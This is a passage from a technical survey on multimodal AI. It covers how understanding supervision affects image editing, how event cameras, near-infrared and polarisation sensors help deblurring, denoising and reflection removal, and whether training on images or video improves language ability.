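The comparison also tests something narrower than whether training on text and images together helps. The planner and the executor both came from a model that had been trained on understanding and generation, so each already had whatever benefit joint training provides. The only difference was whether, in the last training step, one model learned the whole process or two models each learned part of it.

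### Improving an editor with understanding

Other researchers have started from a finished model and tried to make it edit better. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision*, did this with BAGEL. Their method, UNO, freezes the branch that interprets images and makes it work from the half-finished picture in the other branch. From these noisy tokens, the frozen branch has to produce a caption of the final picture and predict the features that BAGEL's own encoder would extract from it. Only the drawing branch can change, so it learns to make its unfinished pictures easier to interpret. The loss is

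total = drawing error + λ₁ × caption error + λ₂ × feature error

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two added parts.

With UNO, BAGEL's score on the English version of GEdit-Bench rose from 6.52 to 7.17. Most of that gain came from the new training data, since training BAGEL on the same edits without captions or features raised its score to 7.00. Adding both captions and features contributed the other 0.17, about a quarter of the total gain. Adding either one alone brought the score to 7.09. On the Chinese version, the two together added 0.24 of a total gain of 0.70, even though all the new instructions were in English.

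Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-Edit*, put the understanding into the instructions instead. They took ordinary questions about images and hid them inside requests for edits. The model might have to count the objects in a picture and then make one change if a suggested number is right and another if it is wrong. After training on a selection of these examples, BAGEL improved from 6.86 to 7.29 on GEdit-Bench and from 11.9 to 17.2 on RISEBench. (BAGEL's starting score is higher here because it wrote out its reasoning first.)

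The target pictures came from Nano Banana Pro, a stronger commercial model from Google, so BAGEL was partly learning to imitate a better editor. Zheng and colleagues describe the editing gains as expected. Training on AnyEdit, an existing collection with simpler instructions, had already raised the RISEBench score to 14.7.

They also repeated the training with the understanding branch frozen. The GEdit-Bench score stayed at 6.81, so improvement on ordinary edits depended on letting that branch change. But the RISEBench score still reached 16.7, which preserved nearly all of the gain. If the hidden questions had worked by making BAGEL better at reasoning about images, one would expect freezing the branch to reduce the RISEBench gain more than the GEdit-Bench gain. The team overlooks the RISEBench result when it concludes that freezing the branch leaves "almost no improvement" in editing.

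The cleanest test of transfer to image editing uses no editing examples in training. In *PairUni*, Zheng, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying the right ones. The models earned rewards for answering questions about images and for producing pictures that a scoring model rated highly. Each question was paired with a description to draw, about either the same picture or a similar one.

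BAGEL's score on ImgEdit, another editing benchmark, rose from 3.38 to 3.51. It rose to only 3.39 when the questions and descriptions were paired at random, so the benefit depended on training both skills on related content. A second model, Lumina-DiMOO, improved slightly on all four kinds of edit in the test, but got worse on all four with random pairs.

BAGEL's starting score on ImgEdit is 3.28 in *Uni-Edit* and 3.20 in *UniSpace* (2026). That difference of 0.08 is more than half the gain of 0.13. Scores from different papers can't settle which method works best, because a change in settings can matter as much as the method. Comparisons within one paper, such as the one between matched and random pairs, are more reliable.

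Training on edits may also improve a model's understanding. *HiUni* (2026) reports that, with the total amount of training held fixed, adding edits to the mixture raised the average understanding score from 62.6 to 64.5, with gains on four of six benchmarks.

### What commercial models can and can't tell us

The best image-editing models are commercial. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) compares several of them on two tests, one with a single source picture and one with several. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 4.65 out of 5 on one test and 4.74 on the other. ByteDance's Seedream5 Pro averaged 4.62 and 4.71, Nano Banana Pro 4.46 and 4.61, and Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 Pro 4.38 and 4.55.

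Scores this close to the top make it hard to distinguish the leading models. Swift-Image-3B, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, averaged 4.35 on the test where GPT-Image-2 scored 4.74. Scores differ more on requests that need reasoning. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests many of the same models and the newer GPT-Image-2.5 Flare on such requests, and its scores for single categories range from 0 to 100.

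Open unified models have improved quickly too. *UniSpace* reports ImgEdit scores of 3.20 for BAGEL, 3.90 for SenseNova-U1 and 4.41 for the much larger Emu3.5.

None of these rankings shows whether joint training is the reason. Deng and colleagues noted in 2025 that the techniques behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, then the leading commercial systems, were undisclosed. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model is unified or a pipeline, what it was trained on, or how well it would have done without training on text. Finding out would require retraining the model with one component removed, which only the developer can do. The best evidence on causes therefore comes from small open models, and nobody outside the companies knows how well it applies to large ones.

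### Who marks the edits?

Other models assign most of these scores. For GEdit-Bench, GPT-4.1 gives each edit one mark for following the instruction and another for picture quality. The overall mark is the square root of their product, so a beautiful picture that ignores the request gets zero. For IntelligentBench, GPT-4o compares each edit with the source picture and a reference answer, then gives it 0, 1 or 2 points.

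GPT-4o judged the images in IntelligentBench and was also one of the models tested. It came first with 78.9. The ranking may well be right, but the score could be biased because GPT-4o graded its own images. The score also excludes the 32 of 350 requests that it declined.

Judges can also miss unwanted changes. Deng and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tended to change parts of the picture it hadn't been asked to change. Yet GPT-4.1, as the judge, gave it the highest score in their comparison for following instructions, 7.85 against BAGEL's 7.36. Software that compares the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel would catch such changes, even those too small for a person to notice.

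Human judges reward what they can see. AI judges like GPT-4.1 learned from human text and pictures and apply criteria that people wrote. If an editing model reproduced the exact texture of a fabric in more detail than anyone could make out, it would get the same score as a convincing imitation. Editing scores therefore can't register an improvement beyond human perception. In the missing-frame task, by contrast, a camera recorded the right answer, so software can measure how close the model came.

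Most edits have no such recording. In the cabinet example, one model might draw the open drawers empty and another might fill them with folded blankets. Both can get full marks because, as with the closed cardboard boxes, the photograph doesn't show what is inside.

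## Do sensors beyond the eye help to restore and edit photographs?

Some edits have a right answer. When someone asks an editing model to sharpen a blurred photograph or remove the reflection from a shop window, they want to see what was in front of the camera. The damaged photograph often lacks that information, so an extra sensor could help a lot.

### Undoing blur with an event camera

While a camera's shutter is open, each pixel adds up the light that reaches it. If something moves during the exposure, the pixel collects light from several parts of the scene but records only the total, so the photograph doesn't show when the light from each part arrived.

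An event camera records changes instead of pictures. Each pixel sends a signal, called an *event*, whenever the brightness there has risen or fallen by a set proportion. The event gives the pixel's position, the time to about a microsecond, and the direction of the change. If nothing moves and the light is steady, the camera records no events.

Pan, Scheerlinck and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing a Blurry Frame Alive at High Frame-Rate with an Event Camera*, worked out how to combine the two recordings. Let L(t) be a pixel's brightness at time t, and f the middle of the exposure. Then

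L(t) = L(f) × exp(c × E(t))

where E(t) is the number of upward events minus the number of downward events between f and t (with the sign reversed for times before f). The threshold c is the change in the logarithm of brightness that triggers an event. The blurred photograph records the average brightness over the exposure:

B = L(f) × average of exp(c × E(t))

The photograph provides B and the events provide the average, so a division gives the sharp value L(f).

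Suppose the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds and c is 0.1. A pixel shows a dark coat with a brightness of 40 for the first 6 milliseconds, then a white wall with a brightness of 120 once the coat moves away. The change triggers 11 upward events, because exp(11 × 0.1) is about 3. The multiplier is 1 for 60% of the exposure and 3 for the other 40%, so it averages 1.8, and the photograph records 40 × 1.8 = 72. Dividing 72 by 1.8 gives the coat's brightness of 40, and multiplying that by 3 gives the wall's brightness of 120. The photograph alone isn't enough to recover these values, because a pixel with a brightness of 72 throughout, or 24 for half the exposure and 120 for the other half, would also be recorded as 72.

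The result depends on the threshold, c. If c were 0.15, the same 11 events would imply a fivefold jump, and the coat would come out at 27 instead of 40. Pan and colleagues' software tries different thresholds and looks for a picture with little noise and edges where the events occurred. It has to find only one number for the whole picture, whereas ordinary deblurring must estimate an unknown movement at every point. The software needs no training data, and it can turn one blurred frame into a short video with about 200 times the original frame rate.

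### What the events are worth in decibels

Researchers usually score restored pictures by *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, or PSNR, in decibels (dB). For brightness values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

A score of 30 dB means a typical error of about 8 brightness levels, and every extra 3 dB halves the squared error.

In 2018, Pan and colleagues' formula scored 29.06 dB with simulated event-camera data on GoPro, a standard deblurring test whose blur comes from averaging frames of high-speed video. The best network without event data scored higher, at 30.26 dB, after training on GoPro.

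Networks have since learned to use events too. Xue, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Based Motion Deblurring Using Task-Oriented 3D Gaussian Event Representations*, compare methods on GoPro and two other tests. HS-ERGB has real events but computer-made blur, and in REBlur both are real. Two of the networks, HINet and UFPNet, appear both with and without events, which gives the fairest comparison (all scores in dB):

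| Method | Events | GoPro | HS-ERGB | REBlur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINet | No | 32.71 | 27.32 | 35.58 |
| HINet | Yes | 34.63 | 27.66 | 37.92 |
| UFPNet | No | 34.06 | 27.64 | 36.11 |
| UFPNet | Yes | 35.22 | 27.68 | 37.97 |
| The 2018 formula | Yes | 29.06 | 23.93 | 36.52 |
| Xue and colleagues' network | Yes | 36.86 | 28.55 | 38.68 |

Adding events improved the two networks by 2.34 and 1.86 dB on real blur, reducing squared error by 42% and 35%. They gained almost nothing on HS-ERGB, perhaps because neither was designed for events. Xue and colleagues' network beat the best network without events by 2.80 dB on GoPro, 0.91 dB on HS-ERGB and 2.53 dB on REBlur.

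The formula's score on REBlur partly supports the instrument objection. Without any training, the formula beat every network in the comparison that didn't use events, so much of the advantage on those recordings comes from the sensor. The best trained network still had 39% less squared error than the formula. On the other two tests, the formula did badly and training made a much bigger difference.

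An ablation can make a sensor look more useful than it is. In *ClearSight* (2025), a network scored 31.64 dB on GoPro with photographs alone and 36.29 dB with events added. But networks designed for photographs alone score much higher than 31.64 dB, so the gain over the best of them is smaller than 4.65 dB. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Event-Based Image Deblurring* (Sun, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning score of 42.79 dB on another dataset, but all 15 ranked teams were competing to build a method that uses events, so the contest scores don't show how much events add.

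Events can also make a result worse. Operators often raise the camera's threshold to suppress false events, but then faint edges and slow movements trigger no events. *RED* (Leng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) imitated this on GoPro. With complete events, five earlier networks scored between 35.47 and 37.09 dB, ahead of the 35.05 dB of DSTN, a method that uses only ordinary video. With 20% of the events missing, all five fell below DSTN because they had learned to rely on complete events. RED's own network, which trained with events missing at random, dropped only from 37.63 to 37.21 dB.

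### Recovering a face or inventing one

A model restoring a photograph can recover details that the recordings determine, or invent details because pictures of that kind usually have them. An invented detail is right only by luck or because the scene was typical.

Suppose a face is so blurred that the photograph fits open eyes and closed eyes equally well. At one pixel, an open eye would have a brightness of 60 and a closed lid 180. A model trained to minimise squared error draws the average, 120, which looks like a grey smear. It is off by 60 either way, so its squared error is 3,600. A generative editor draws one of the two possibilities sharply. It is right half the time and off by 120 the other half, so its average squared error is 7,200. This doubled error lowers its peak signal-to-noise ratio by 3 dB, even though its face looks far better.

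Events could show whether the eye was open, because a dark iris moving across a pixel triggers events that a plain eyelid doesn't. The editor could then draw a face that is both sharp and correct. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that restorations that look better come with more uncertainty about whether their details are true. This trade-off depends on how uncertain the problem is to begin with, and a sensor can reduce that initial uncertainty.

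It matters whether a real sensor recorded the scene. The survey *Event Camera Guided Visual Media Restoration & 3D Reconstruction* (2025) describes a method that generates artificial events from an ordinary photograph and then uses them to remove the blur. By the data-processing inequality, events computed from the photograph add no information about the particular face in it.

A restored photograph can score well even when part of it is invented. *HalluGen* (2025) warns that the usual measures are poor at catching small, local errors. A restored GoPro picture that was perfect except for 400 pixels around the eyes, each off by 120, would still score about 40 dB, higher than any method in the table above. Judging pictures by how they look can miss such errors too. *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (2026) focuses on perceptual quality, realism and whether the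 face still looks like the same person, and a face restored with open eyes when the person's eyes were closed could do well on all three.

### Do events improve fidelity as well as appearance?

*EvBS* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the fidelity and appearance of restored pictures on two sets of real blurred recordings, EVRB and REVD. It used PSNR, among other measures, for fidelity and LPIPS for appearance. LPIPS compares the features that a vision network extracts from the restored picture and the true one, and a lower score is better.

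| Network | Events in use | EVRB: PSNR | EVRB: LPIPS | REVD: PSNR | REVD: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAFNet | No | 24.13 | 0.473 | 24.74 | 0.452 |
| NAFNet, adapted | No | 26.24 | 0.419 | 26.55 | 0.399 |
| EFNet | Yes | 25.77 | 0.419 | 26.39 | 0.394 |
| EFNet, adapted | Yes | 28.17 | 0.375 | 28.96 | 0.363 |

The network that uses events scores better on both PSNR and LPIPS, before and after adaptation. If it were only adding sharper detail that wasn't in the scene, LPIPS would probably improve but PSNR would get worse. The two networks also differ in design, though, so events may not explain the whole difference.

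The adapted NAFNet is trained with the help of events but runs on photographs alone. Jung and colleagues search the new recordings for patches that happen to be sharp, blur them artificially with movements calculated from the events, and train the network to undo the blur. The adapted NAFNet then has a higher PSNR than the unadapted EFNet, which uses both photographs and events.

Part of that improvement didn't require events. DADeblur, an earlier method that takes the movements from ordinary video, had already raised NAFNet from 24.13 to 25.23 dB on EVRB, so events can account for at most the remaining 1.01 dB. The training patches and events also came from the recordings used in the test, so the result shows that events can help tune a network to particular scenes, but not that the benefit carries over to new ones.

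### Near-infrared light for dark photographs

Photographs taken in the dark are grainy because few particles of light reach each pixel. If a pixel collects 10 on average, the count varies at random by about 3, or roughly 30%. With 1,000, it varies by about 3%. A near-infrared lamp can supply extra light that people can't see but many camera chips can detect.

The infrared picture is clean but has no colour. Its brightness can also differ from the visible scene's, since a dye that looks black may reflect infrared strongly. *Frequency-Decomposed INR for NIR-Assisted Low-Light RGB Image Denoising* (2026) calls this mismatch the primary challenge. Its method takes the broad areas of colour from the photograph and the fine texture from the infrared picture. An infrared lamp also casts shadows that aren't in the photograph. A model that copies every infrared edge will add these shadows, and they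 will look like real detail.

In an ablation in *DarkVisionNet* (2023), a baseline that simply merges features from the photograph and the near-infrared picture scores 28.87 dB, and extra training targets for each picture raise the score to 29.30 dB. Because the baseline already receives the infrared picture, this difference measures the benefit of better merging, not the value of infrared. The case for near-infrared therefore depends more on physics than on these numbers.

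### Polarisation and reflections in glass

Light waves vibrate in different directions, but people can barely sense the direction. Light that reflects off glass at a slant vibrates mostly in one direction, which makes it *polarised*. A filter that passes only one direction dims the reflection when turned the right way, so photographers have long used these filters for pictures of shop windows.

Suppose a pixel gets 60 units of light from behind the glass and 40 from a reflection. In the ideal case, at an angle of about 56 degrees, the reflection is fully polarised and the light from behind is hardly polarised. A polarising filter then passes about 30 units of the light from behind at any rotation. It passes all 40 units of the reflection in one position and none after a quarter turn. The two readings are 70 and 30, so the reflection is 40 and the scene behind the glass is 60. An ordinary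 photograph records only the total of 100, which could be split between the two in any proportion. At other angles the separation is less clean, and a network has to learn it.

Ablations in reflection removal isolate the sensor's contribution. *Polarized Reflection Removal with Perfect Alignment in the Wild* (2020) kept the network the same but replaced its polarised inputs with an ordinary picture. The peak signal-to-noise ratio for the scene behind the glass fell from 34.62 to 31.92 dB, so polarisation had removed nearly half the squared error. In one example, the network without polarisation treated the scene as the reflection. *Reflection Removal Using Recurrent Polarization-to-Polarization Network* (2024) found a similar difference, with 34.95 dB for polarised input and 32.93 dB without it.

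### Two cameras, few recordings and better competition

An extra sensor helps only if the model can match the sensor's pixels to the photograph's. If two cameras sit 2 cm apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 1 m away shifts by 20 pixels between their images and one 5 m away shifts by 4, so no single correction aligns both. Sun and colleagues note that all the methods in the competition assume aligned inputs. Hybrid chips that record images and events together, like those in *MIPI 2025 Challenge on Deblurring for Hybrid EVS Camera* (2025), avoid the problem. But their events may still lack colour, and *Monochromatic Event Guided Image Deblurring with Event-triggering-aware Decomposition* (2025) adds a separate network to stop colours from bleeding across edges.

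Real paired recordings are scarce for both event cameras and near-infrared. Partly for this reason, Xu, Zhang and colleagues collected a new dataset for *NIR-Assisted Image Denoising* (2024). Training on simulated events instead can lower a network's scores. In *ClearSight*, the event-based network EFNet scored 38.02 dB on REBlur after extra training on 486 real pairs, but only 27.43 dB without it. *Event-Based Motion Estimation via Oriented Distance Fields* (2026) tested networks on a different set of real pictures that none of them had trained on. A version of EFNet scored 25.56 dB, below the 26.25 dB of Restormer, which gets only the photograph, though EFNet scored higher on structural similarity.

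Methods for ordinary cameras keep improving. The best GoPro score for a single photograph was 30.26 dB in Pan and colleagues' comparison, and *MIORe & VAR-MIORe* (2025) cites 34.60 dB for a newer network, AdaRevD. Event-based methods have improved even more, to the 37.63 dB of Leng and colleagues. The closest result without events now comes from video. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) reports 36.12 dB using neighbouring frames, about 1.5 dB lower, as far as scores from different papers are comparable. Neighbouring frames can supply real information, since a face blurred in one frame may be sharp in the next. They help much less if the face is blurred in every frame, and they aren't available if someone took only one photograph.

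## Does learning one modality improve a model's other abilities?

Data from an event camera helps restore a photograph of the same scene. Some optimists think training on another sense will also make a model more capable in general, even at text-only tasks, and that advanced AI will therefore arrive sooner.

### From new senses to faster progress

*LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* uses a thought experiment to argue that some things are easier to learn from images than from text. A person wakes up with no knowledge of anything and has to guess the next number in a sequence such as 58, 2, 74, 578. A language model starts training in roughly this position, because it receives words only as numbers. It may learn that 34 ("I") often comes before 51 ("am"), and eventually that 765 ("elephant") goes with 383 ("big"). But a picture shows how the parts of an elephant fit together much more easily than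 a written description does.

According to the essay, a model could in principle work out space, motion and cause from text alone, but this would take an enormous amount of computing, and data from another sense would provide the same understanding with less. Many weaknesses that sceptics find in language models, such as trouble with puzzles about moving objects, may come from a lack of such data. If models can already do so much with so few senses, adding more could bring rapid progress soon. The essay presents this as bad news because AI companies will probably add video to their training long before safety researchers make comparable progress.

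In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave. They add a practical reason for training on pictures and video: good text is running out, while the visual world offers an endless supply of data.

Training on a new modality makes a model more capable in general only if the learning transfers, meaning the model also improves at other tasks. A model that trains on video and then answers questions about videos has gained one skill. Text-only tasks are the clearest test of transfer, because the model can't use the new sense to get information about the question.

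### Learning Othello with and without the board

The board game Othello offers a small test of whether seeing something makes it easier to learn. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, trained one model on lists of moves, such as "C4, E6", and another on the same lists plus a picture of the board at each step. Both had to predict the next move. The table shows how often the predicted move was legal, and how often it was the one the player actually made:

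| Training games | Legal: moves only | Legal: moves and pictures | Exact: moves only | Exact: moves and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 91.3% | 20.5% | 27.2% |
| 5,000 | 90.8% | 93.6% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| 10,000 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 33.8% | 33.5% |
| 20,000 | 92.9% | 93.8% | 39.3% | 36.7% |

The model trained with pictures reached 92.9% legal moves after 3,000 games, while the model trained without them took 20,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from both modalities is more efficient.

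That comparison is not quite fair, because the encoder that turned the pictures into embeddings had trained on all 20,000 games, even when the main model got only 1,000. Chen and colleagues also tried three simpler encoders, none of which had trained on Othello. With those, the share of legal moves was 91.8 to 92.4%, no better than the moves-only model's share with 20,000 games. Much of the apparent benefit of the pictures may therefore come from the encoder's extra training.

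Software drew each board from the list of moves, so by the data-processing inequality the pictures add no information about the next move beyond what the list already provides. They only save the model from having to track the discs. The essay predicts this kind of help, but the benefit for predicting exact moves disappeared as the number of games grew. The model also had the pictures during the test, so the experiment can't show whether training with them would help a model that later gets only the moves.

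### Synergy and competition

For larger models, researchers use *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. In 2023 Aghajanyan and colleagues extended these formulas to mixtures of two modalities. In simplified form, their law is

loss on the mixture = average of the two separate losses − synergy + competition

Competition arises because both kinds of data have to share the model's weights. In the formula, it shrinks as the model and the dataset grow, while synergy stays the same. Suppose that in a small model synergy lowers the loss by 0.05 and competition raises it by 0.20. Mixing the modalities then raises the loss by 0.15, but it lowers the loss once the model is large enough for competition to fall below 0.05.

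The formula gives a single loss for the mixture, so it can't show which modality benefits from the other. More recent experiments have measured each modality's effect on the other separately.

### Which abilities help which

Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a study from Meta, tested transfer between language, understanding images and producing images. They kept one kind of training data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another kind. The results depended strongly on the direction:

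| Added data | Language | Understanding images | Producing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better | Better |
| Images to understand | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Images to produce | About the same | About the same | – |

Training on text improved image generation even in models that generated images without a written prompt, so better understanding of prompts can't be the whole explanation. Han and colleagues attribute the slight harm to language ability mostly to the captions, which differ in style from ordinary text. They found the same overall pattern with three other ways of encoding images.

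The models with the most added data trained on 250 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, so they also used about five times as much computing. A second set of runs avoids this problem by training every model on one trillion tokens and changing only the mixture. The table shows some of these runs. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 16 is like choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. GenEval checks whether pictures match their descriptions.

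| Text / understanding / production | Perplexity (lower is better) | Language tests | Image understanding | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45% | 19.27 | 41.9 | 32.7 | 0.148 |
| 50 / 25 / 25% | 15.98 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 0.219 |
| 70 / 15 / 15% | 15.68 | 47.0 | 38.1 | 0.219 |
| 90 / 5 / 5% | 15.48 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 0.204 |
| 70 / 25 / 5% | 15.68 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 0.237 |

Raising the share of text in the training data from 10% to 70% improved the model's image understanding score from 32.7 to 38.1, even though it trained on only a third as much image data. This is good evidence that language helps vision, but some of the gain may come from better reading, since the test questions were written.

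Training on pictures did not improve language in turn, and every cut in the share of text made perplexity worse. The earlier runs are also evidence against the idea that pictures can make up for scarce text. With text fixed at 50 billion tokens, four times as much image data brought no clear improvement in language, even though the model used far more computing.

### Pictures replaced by blanks

Removing pictures from training usually removes their captions too, which changes the text a model learns from. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, avoided this by training pairs of models on the same text, captions included. One model in each pair got the pictures, and the other got blank padding of the same length, so both used the same amount of computing. They did this at six model sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters.

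On ordinary text, the two models' losses never differed by more than about 0.13%, and the average difference was practically zero. Their average scores on 15 language tests were also nearly the same, though the model trained with pictures did better in some categories.

On text that came with pictures, the model with blanks had a higher loss than the other model, by 3.4% at the smallest computing budget and 8.1% at the largest. But the other model could use the picture while predicting the text. As with the car on the dark road, the gap therefore combines the effect of training on pictures with the information in the current picture.

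Training on pictures also improved spatial reasoning in text-only tests. During training, the largest model gained a lasting advantage at locating objects, navigating and planning from written descriptions. Its gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent. This is the best evidence for the argument from new senses, because a modality available only in training improved performance on tasks without pictures. The benefit was narrow, though, and didn't raise the average language score.

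Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned pictures slightly worsened it. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all the mixtures did slightly worse than text alone. Han and colleagues found that video slightly worsened perplexity. The effect of pictures and video on language is apparently so small that whether they help or harm can vary between experiments.

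### Why solid colours improved a language model

Han and colleagues also trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images of varying complexity. The models had to learn to produce the images. Compared with training on the text alone, perplexity changed as follows:

| Images added to the text | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
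| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The images that improved the model's language ability most were blank, such as a plain green rectangle. Such an image can't teach a model about objects or physics, so the improvement must have another cause. Han and colleagues think that simple images let the image and language tasks support each other without competing much for the model's capacity, but they don't explain in detail how the tasks support each other.

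If a model's language improves after training on data from a new sense, such as radar, it may not have learned about the world from that data. Meaningless recordings might have had the same effect. Researchers would need to train another model on noise to find out.

The effect also depends on the model's design. In a related test, sharing all the weights between text and images made them interfere with each other and raised perplexity by 0.272. Giving each modality its own *feed-forward layers*, which process tokens one at a time, lowered perplexity by 0.211. Also separating the *attention layers*, which let tokens exchange information, removed most of that benefit. Design had a similar effect in the matched experiments on understanding and producing images.

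### Removing yellow from half the training

Real photographs mix so many concepts that it is hard to tell which ones transfer. Han and colleagues therefore also used computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. They could, for example, remove every yellow object from the pictures a model learned to produce, but keep yellow in the captions and questions it learned to understand. If the model could then draw a yellow object, its knowledge of yellow must have transferred. They also tested transfer in the reverse direction and trained control models on data without the concept.

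Knowledge of colours and shapes didn't transfer between understanding and production in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than a model that had never encountered yellow. Knowledge of size, number and position did transfer from understanding to production, but only number transferred the other way, and only slightly.

A model may still have learned something it can't use yet. To check this, the researchers trained the models for 2,000 more steps on data that included the missing colour or shape. Models that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it much faster than the control models did. Their average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Models that had only answered questions about a colour learned to draw it no faster than the controls, though those that had answered questions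 about a shape benefited slightly.

Producing images therefore seems to prepare a model to understand some things better, even though it had no clear effect on the general tests. Han and colleagues suggest this is because drawing requires fine detail about boundaries and depth that most tests of understanding don't need.

### Facts that stay in one modality

Unlike a person, a unified multimodal model that can draw a football shirt with the number 10 on it often can't say what the number is. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 350 invented facts in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* In one, a fictional person called Arvenbrock has a shirt with the number 10. The models trained on pictures of the shirt with captions that never mentioned the number. Li and colleagues then asked them in writing, "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?"

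| Model | Right in its pictures | Right in text | Right in text after worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 17.1% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

After training on the pictures, only SenseNova-U1 did better than chance, which was about 16%. Li and colleagues describe this as direct but uneven transfer. That somewhat overstates the result, because SenseNova-U1 gave only about 14 more right answers than guessing would produce, and nine of those came from questions with only two possible answers. It drew the right shirt number 88% of the time but never gave it correctly in text.

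The last column shows clearer transfer. For half of the invented people and objects, Li and colleagues added written questions and answers, along with worked examples in which the model draws the object, describes it and then answers. They tested the models on the other half. SenseNova-U1 now named the right shape for 84% of the badges, compared with 20% by guessing. But none of the models could give any of the shirt numbers or book titles.

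Letting the models draw a picture before answering helped further. GLM-Omni's average rose from 26.9% to 41.1%, and it got 36% of the shirt numbers right. So the model had learned some of these numbers but could recall them only by drawing a picture first.

Facts also transfer poorly from text to pictures, as the experiments with changed facts in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* showed. But the best success rates, about 92% in text and 18.5% in pictures, came from different combinations of model and editing method. The combination with the highest success rate in pictures succeeded 76.3% of the time in text.

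That is still a large gap, although the two scores aren't equally strict. The text score only required the first token of the answer to be right, while the picture score required another model to confirm that the change was visible. The researchers suggest that the change often weakens before it reaches the part of the model that produces images.

These results are evidence against the idea that a new sense improves everything a model does. A model can learn something through one modality and be unable to use it in another, even when the same weights process both.

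### Does it matter when a model starts to see?

Many developers train a language model first and add images later. If learning from text and images together helps a model learn each one, this order should produce a worse model than training on both from the start. Han and colleagues tested this prediction with a budget of one trillion tokens. They trained models on text alone for between 0 and 800 billion tokens, then on equal amounts of text and image data.

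The later a model began training on images, the worse it did at nearly every visual task. But the models that began later also trained on fewer images. The model that trained on text and images from the start got 500 billion tokens of image data, while the one that trained longest on text alone before images were added got 100 billion.

Another experiment kept the amount of image data the same and examined the models' internal activity. When a model had trained on text for a long time before images were introduced, its image-processing layers were less active, and it gave less attention to the image when answering a question. Han and colleagues call this "vision laziness". For example, a model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow may answer "yellow" even when the banana in the photograph is green.

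They also taught models text, image understanding and image generation one after another, in all six possible orders. Every order did worse on visual tasks than teaching all three together. Repeating a little of the earlier material helped only slightly.

Finally, Han and colleagues checked their main findings with larger models. These had 13.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion were active for each token, and trained on two trillion tokens:

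| Training | Language tests | Image understanding | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% text, images from the start | 52.9 | 41.4 | 0.467 |
| 50% text, images only after 60% of training | 51.8 | 40.7 | 0.471 |
| 70% text, images from the start | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.482 |

When the first two models got the same amount of image data, the one that started late scored less than a point lower on image understanding and slightly higher on GenEval. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of these differences could be luck. Starting early probably helps, but the steep losses in the first experiment seem to come largely from having fewer images.

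The 70% model got as much data for image understanding as the other two but only a fifth as much for image generation. It did better on all three measures, though its score for predicting images was slightly worse. This supports the finding that language helps vision. But none of the larger models trained on text alone, so the check can't show whether images improve language at this size.

Frontier models are much larger still. Han and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of transfer could appear above a trillion parameters, where a model might use its image-generation ability to simulate physical events.

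### The missing test with a sense people lack

The Han, Tong, Wu and Li studies all used text and ordinary pictures or video, so they can't show whether training on radar, thermal images or brain waves would improve a model's language or reasoning. Han and colleagues expect their main findings to hold for other modalities but say this still needs to be tested.

UniSense can't settle the question either, because its design kept sensor training from changing its answers to ordinary written questions.

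Researchers could repeat the blank-padding experiment with radar. Three models would train on the same text, including written descriptions of radar recordings, with the same amount of computing. One would also get the recordings, another would get blanks, and the third would get random noise, to rule out the effect that Han and colleagues saw with solid colours. All three would then take the same text-only tests.

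Training on senses that people lack may improve a model's other abilities less than training on photographs does. Training on pictures improved performance on written tasks about positions and routes, which people often describe in words. The matched experiments on image editing also suggest that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common. People have written very little about what a squat looks like in radar echoes, so learning to recognise one may help a model with few written questions. Satellite records may help more, because people write a lot about weather, crops and floods.

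## What keeps the gains below what the sensors allow?

Physics limits what any model can learn from a sensor, as diffraction does for the radar and the closed boxes. Models often gain less than physics allows, and there are five common explanations. The new signal may repeat information the model already has. Paired recordings are scarce. Captions leave out most of what a sensor records. Models do worse in places they didn't train in. And engineers discard information when they turn measurements into pictures.

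### Do all models end up with the same picture of the world?

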